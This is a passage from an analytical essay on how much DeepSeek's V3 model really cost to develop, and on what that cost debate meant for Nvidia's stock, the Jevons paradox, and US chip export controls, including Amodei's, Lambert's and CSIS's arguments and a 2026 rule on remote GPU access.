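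There are also no figures for 2024, when DeepSeek developed V3. Its own costs were probably lower than in 2025, since it had fewer staff and far fewer users before R1 made it famous. If it bought many of its H20s in 2024, though, its spending that year could have been higher. An estimate of $500 million seems too high for DeepSeek's own spending around the time of V3, but possible for everything it and High-Flyer ran together.

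A stock market listing could settle much of this. TMTPost's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* reported in July that DeepSeek planned to finish its financial statements by the end of December 2026. According to Huang, Reuters reported in September that DeepSeek had chosen CITIC Securities to take it public on Shanghai's STAR Market. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) cites an October Wall Street Journal report that the listing could come early in 2027.

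A STAR Market prospectus normally covers three years of accounts and describes a company's dealings with related businesses, so DeepSeek's should include 2024 and show what High-Flyer charged it for chips. It may not include V3's cost, since Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of individual models even though they had MiniMax's and Z.ai's filings.

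## What did the cost argument change in the debate over chips and export controls?

Most people first heard of the $5.576 million figure about a month after DeepSeek published it. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and within a week its free app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded iPhone app in the United States. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by just under 17%. Carew, Cooper and Banerjee reported for Reuters that this cut $592.7 billion from the company's value, the largest one-day loss for any Wall Street stock. They attributed the fall to investors' worries about a low-cost Chinese model.

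In Understanding AI's *I don’t believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia’s stock*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee pointed out that DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia's chips and that R1 had already been out for a week when the stock fell. He suspected that traders had learned of President Trump's plan for tariffs on chips made in Taiwan, which Trump announced later that day, but said he couldn't prove it. DeepSeek's app reached the top of the charts only over the weekend before the fall, which makes the delay less odd. The cost figure probably played a part, though nobody can separate its effect from that of R1's quality or the app's sudden popularity.

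### Does cheaper AI need fewer chips?

The sell-off made sense only if cheaper training meant lower demand for chips. Sheehan and Winter-Levy (2025), in *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money*, an interview published by the Carnegie Endowment, thought demand could rise or fall. Nvidia sells less if people use the same amount of AI, but it sells more if each task needs a tenth of the computing and people run more than ten times as many tasks. Economists call the second outcome the Jevons paradox. Spending has gone up since. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) cites the International Energy Agency's figure of over $400 billion in capital spending by five large technology companies in 2025, with a further 75% rise expected in 2026. That would be about $700 billion. Nvidia's shares reached a record high in October 2026, although the company has lost more than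 $2 trillion in value since then. The collapse in demand that investors feared didn't happen, but this doesn't prove that efficiency raised demand, since the companies already had huge plans. OpenAI and its partners had announced up to $500 billion of data centres the week before the sell-off.

### The case that the controls had backfired

Many commentators also concluded that if a Chinese laboratory could match American models for under $6 million, the export controls had apparently failed. Two days after the sell-off, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued more carefully that the controls might be speeding up China's progress. American companies had so much computing power that they felt little pressure to use it well, while the chip shortage forced Chinese engineers to find more efficient methods. Once China could make leading chips of its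 own, which Brookings considered inevitable, it would have both the chips and the efficient methods.

Sheehan also thought DeepSeek's efficiency was probably an indirect effect of the controls. Winter-Levy accepted that the controls could not stop China from training highly capable models, but thought they could still slow the spread of AI through China's economy and armed forces.

Brookings's conclusion depends on DeepSeek's cost claims being accurate, which they very probably are for the final training run. The argument only requires that DeepSeek trained efficiently, so Lambert's accounting doesn't refute it, though it does refute the cruder claim that a few million dollars is enough to develop a frontier model from scratch.

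It is harder to tell how much of the efficiency came from the controls. DeepSeek's communication software is the clearest example of a gain they prompted, but much of its benefit was to make up for the H800's slow links, which the controls had caused. The bigger saving came from the mixture-of-experts design, which DeepSeek refined but did not invent. Gregory Allen, who directs an AI centre at the think tank CSIS, argued in March 2025 that every leading AI company was already trying to become more efficient, and that High-Flyer had been obsessed with efficiency before the controls existed.

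V3 is also a poor test of the later controls, because DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. The 2022 rules covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and connection speed, so Nvidia could comply by reducing only the connection speed. According to CSIS, officials had expected the rules to leave Chinese buyers with the V100, a chip from 2017. They knew by December 2022 that the rules weren't working as intended, but didn't change them until October 2023. Dylan Patel said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that DeepSeek bought its 2,048 H800s in late 2023.

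Some people suspected that DeepSeek had secretly used banned chips. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) found no technical evidence that it had evaded the controls. The researchers could not confirm that DeepSeek used H800s, but calculated that its methods would produce the reported efficiency on them. A proper check would require buying the chips and rebuilding the software. The finding covers only the reported training setup, not any other chips DeepSeek may own. If SemiAnalysis was right that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had at least 10,000 H100s, someone must have smuggled them or otherwise broken the rules.

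### Was V3 unusually cheap?

Dario Amodei, who runs DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, had called for stronger export controls a few weeks before R1 made news. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he accepted the $6 million figure for the sake of argument but denied that DeepSeek had done for that sum what cost American companies billions. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best American models of 2024, had cost Anthropic "a few $10M's" to train.

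He then argued that V3 was no cheaper than one should expect. He guessed that the cost of training a model to a given standard falls about fourfold a year, so by the end of 2024 a model as good as Sonnet should have cost a third or a quarter as much. He also judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet, by an amount equivalent to halving the training budget. Multiplying the two gives

4 × 2 = 8.

V3 could therefore have cost an eighth as much as the American models and still have been on trend. If Sonnet cost $30 million, an eighth of that would be $3.75 million, which is less than DeepSeek reported. Amodei concluded that V3 was on trend at best.

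This allows V3 nearly a full year of progress, but by Amodei's dates the two training runs were only 7 to 10 months apart. If costs fell fourfold a year, they would fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 in that time, or 4.5 to 6.3 with the difference in quality included. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 would then cost $4.7 million to $6.7 million, and DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million is about in the middle of that range.

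The fourfold rate has some independent support. According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), better methods halve the computing needed every eight months, and hardware doubles in performance for the same price every two years. Together, these longer-term trends also come to a factor of four a year. The factor of two for quality has much weaker support, because it is Amodei's own judgement of a rival's model and rests partly on Anthropic's internal tests. Without it, the expected cost would be $9.4 million to $13.4 million, and V3 would look cheap for its date. The comparison depends just as much on Sonnet's exact cost, which Amodei did not disclose. His argument shows that V3 wasn't hundreds of times cheaper than its American rivals, but not whether DeepSeek was slightly ahead of the trend.

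Amodei, like Lambert, distinguished the cost of training a model from the cost of running a company. He wrote that DeepSeek and the American laboratories all had far more chips than their best-known models needed, and used the rest for research and for larger models. He inferred from DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips that its total spending was "not vastly different" from that of American laboratories. That inference now looks wrong, because DeepSeek recorded costs of about $136 million for 2025, while OpenAI spent an estimated $5 billion on research compute alone in 2024. Even a large hidden contribution from High-Flyer would not close that gap.

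His case for controls doesn't depend much on V3, though. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to need millions of chips. He argued that smugglers might hide a billion dollars' worth of chips, but not a hundred billion. Lee, in Understanding AI, was more sceptical. He thought V3 had made it implausible that the United States could keep the Chinese military from training useful models. The remaining aim was to slow the whole Chinese economy, and he wasn't convinced this was worth the ill will. The two disagree mainly about which models matter. Chip controls come too late if a military can get most of the benefit from a model like V3, but if the advantage goes to whoever can build and run the largest systems, V3's training cost is nearly irrelevant.

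### How the cost argument entered policy

In a RAND commentary published on 5 February 2025, Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim reasoned much as Lambert had. They compared AI development to chemistry, where a laboratory tries many mixtures and discards most of them. A shortage of chips may push engineers to use them well, but it also limits how many ideas they can test and how far they can scale up the good ones.

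Lin and Heim added that if scarcity were good for innovation, start-ups with few chips would lead the field. This argument is weak, since start-ups are also short of staff, data and money. Their argument about timing is better. DeepSeek could use 10,000 A100s bought before the controls, and then trained V3 on H800s. They argued that if the government had acted sooner, DeepSeek might have had to use the H20, which they said was 6.7 times slower than the H100.

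Allen's CSIS report quoted the passage of Lambert's post in which he called it deceptive to price a model by the chips in its final run. Allen agreed with the criticism but said DeepSeek itself had not deceived anyone, because its paper was clear about what the figure covered.

Allen repeated the cost argument, without naming Lambert, before a subcommittee of the House science committee on 8 April 2025. His written testimony, *DeepSeek*, said that comparing DeepSeek's $5 million with the hundreds of millions that American firms require was not "apples-to-apples". For DeepSeek's real spending, he cited SemiAnalysis's $1.63 billion estimate for servers rather than Lambert's $500 million a year. Both the report and the testimony wrongly say that the $5.6 million left out post-training, but the error makes no practical difference because the figure includes only 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training,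 worth $10,000.

The CSIS report also quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in July 2024 that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the ban on advanced chips. Liang had an obvious interest in seeing the ban lifted, but he said this months before V3 made DeepSeek famous. He also said that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power for the same results. CSIS attributes this to the H800, but V3's training shows no such loss of efficiency. DeepSeek's H800s ran at 39% of their 16-bit peak, and Meta reported 38% to 43% for the H100s that trained Llama 3 405B. If the H800's slower links hindered DeepSeek on that run, they did so mostly by creating more work for its engineers.

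Allen also argues that without export controls, DeepSeek might have got further with more chips, and that every chip sold to China would have meant one fewer for customers elsewhere, mostly in the United States, because Nvidia couldn't make enough of them. The second claim is easier to accept because nobody can test the first.

### What follows from Lambert's accounting?

Lambert mentions export controls mainly as background, for example to explain why a Chinese company might like to advertise how much it can do with few chips. He does not argue for or against them, but his accounting supports arguments on both sides of the debate.

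If most of the computing goes into experiments, a shortage of chips can slow a laboratory down even when it can afford the final run. At the top of Lambert's range, V3's experiments and final run would have kept DeepSeek's 2,048 chips busy for 284 days. A laboratory with 10,000 H800s could do the same work in 58 days. The smaller laboratory can still build V3, but it can complete only about one such project a year instead of six. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect, because researchers also need time to design experiments and interpret the results.

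But a laboratory can skip many experiments if someone else has published the results. If copying costs a tenth as much as pioneering, as Lambert expected for reasoning models, a laboratory with a tenth of the chips could reproduce the leader's advances at about the same pace, only later. Allen raised a similar worry by comparing AI to the drug industry, where a company spends around $2.4 billion developing a typical new medicine and others can then copy it for a tiny fraction of that. Patents protect drug companies for a while, but he saw no equally strong protection for AI. Chip controls do little to stop this kind of copying. Secrecy about methods, or limits on training with other companies' outputs, would do more.

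Developers who copy earlier work still need chips for the final training run, and they can't copy methods nobody has found yet. Published methods also help whoever has the most computing power. RAND and CSIS expected American companies to apply DeepSeek's techniques on much larger clusters.

Lambert said on the Lex Fridman Podcast around the end of January 2025 that he thought China would be able to train models in almost any case, since 2,000 chips are not that hard to get. He thought strong controls would mainly limit how much AI China could run, because a service on the scale of ChatGPT might need 100,000 chips. Patel gave the example of Meta, which trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs but had bought more than 400,000. This argument concerns the cost of serving users, which neither DeepSeek's $5.576 million nor Lambert's multiplier for experiments includes. DeepSeek's troubles after R1 fit the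 argument fairly well. The company had outages and stopped accepting new users for a time. It blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thought a lack of chips was far more likely.

### What should a rule measure?

Lambert's accounting also matters for rules that set a limit on computing. By his multiplier, a rule that counted only the final run would leave out 67% to 80% of the computing. That would be a major problem if the rule aimed to limit how much research a laboratory can do, though not if it aimed to identify powerful models.

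Current American rules restrict access to chips, regardless of how many operations a training run uses. Since January 2026 the Commerce Department has considered, case by case, licences to sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. In July, AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips to* (2026) reported that exports had been "minimal". A further rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere in the world that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, and it extends licensing to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

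One stated aim of the November rule is to make it harder for such companies to train advanced models (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule's threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. With that many chips, a company could repeat V3's final run in about five months. By Lambert's multiplier, the experiments and final run together would take 15 to 25 months.

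But the threshold applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones. A company could apparently spread its small experiments over several unconnected sites and stay below the limit at each, whereas a large final run needs all its chips connected. The rule may therefore restrict final runs more than it restricts the experiments, which according to Lambert use most of the computing.
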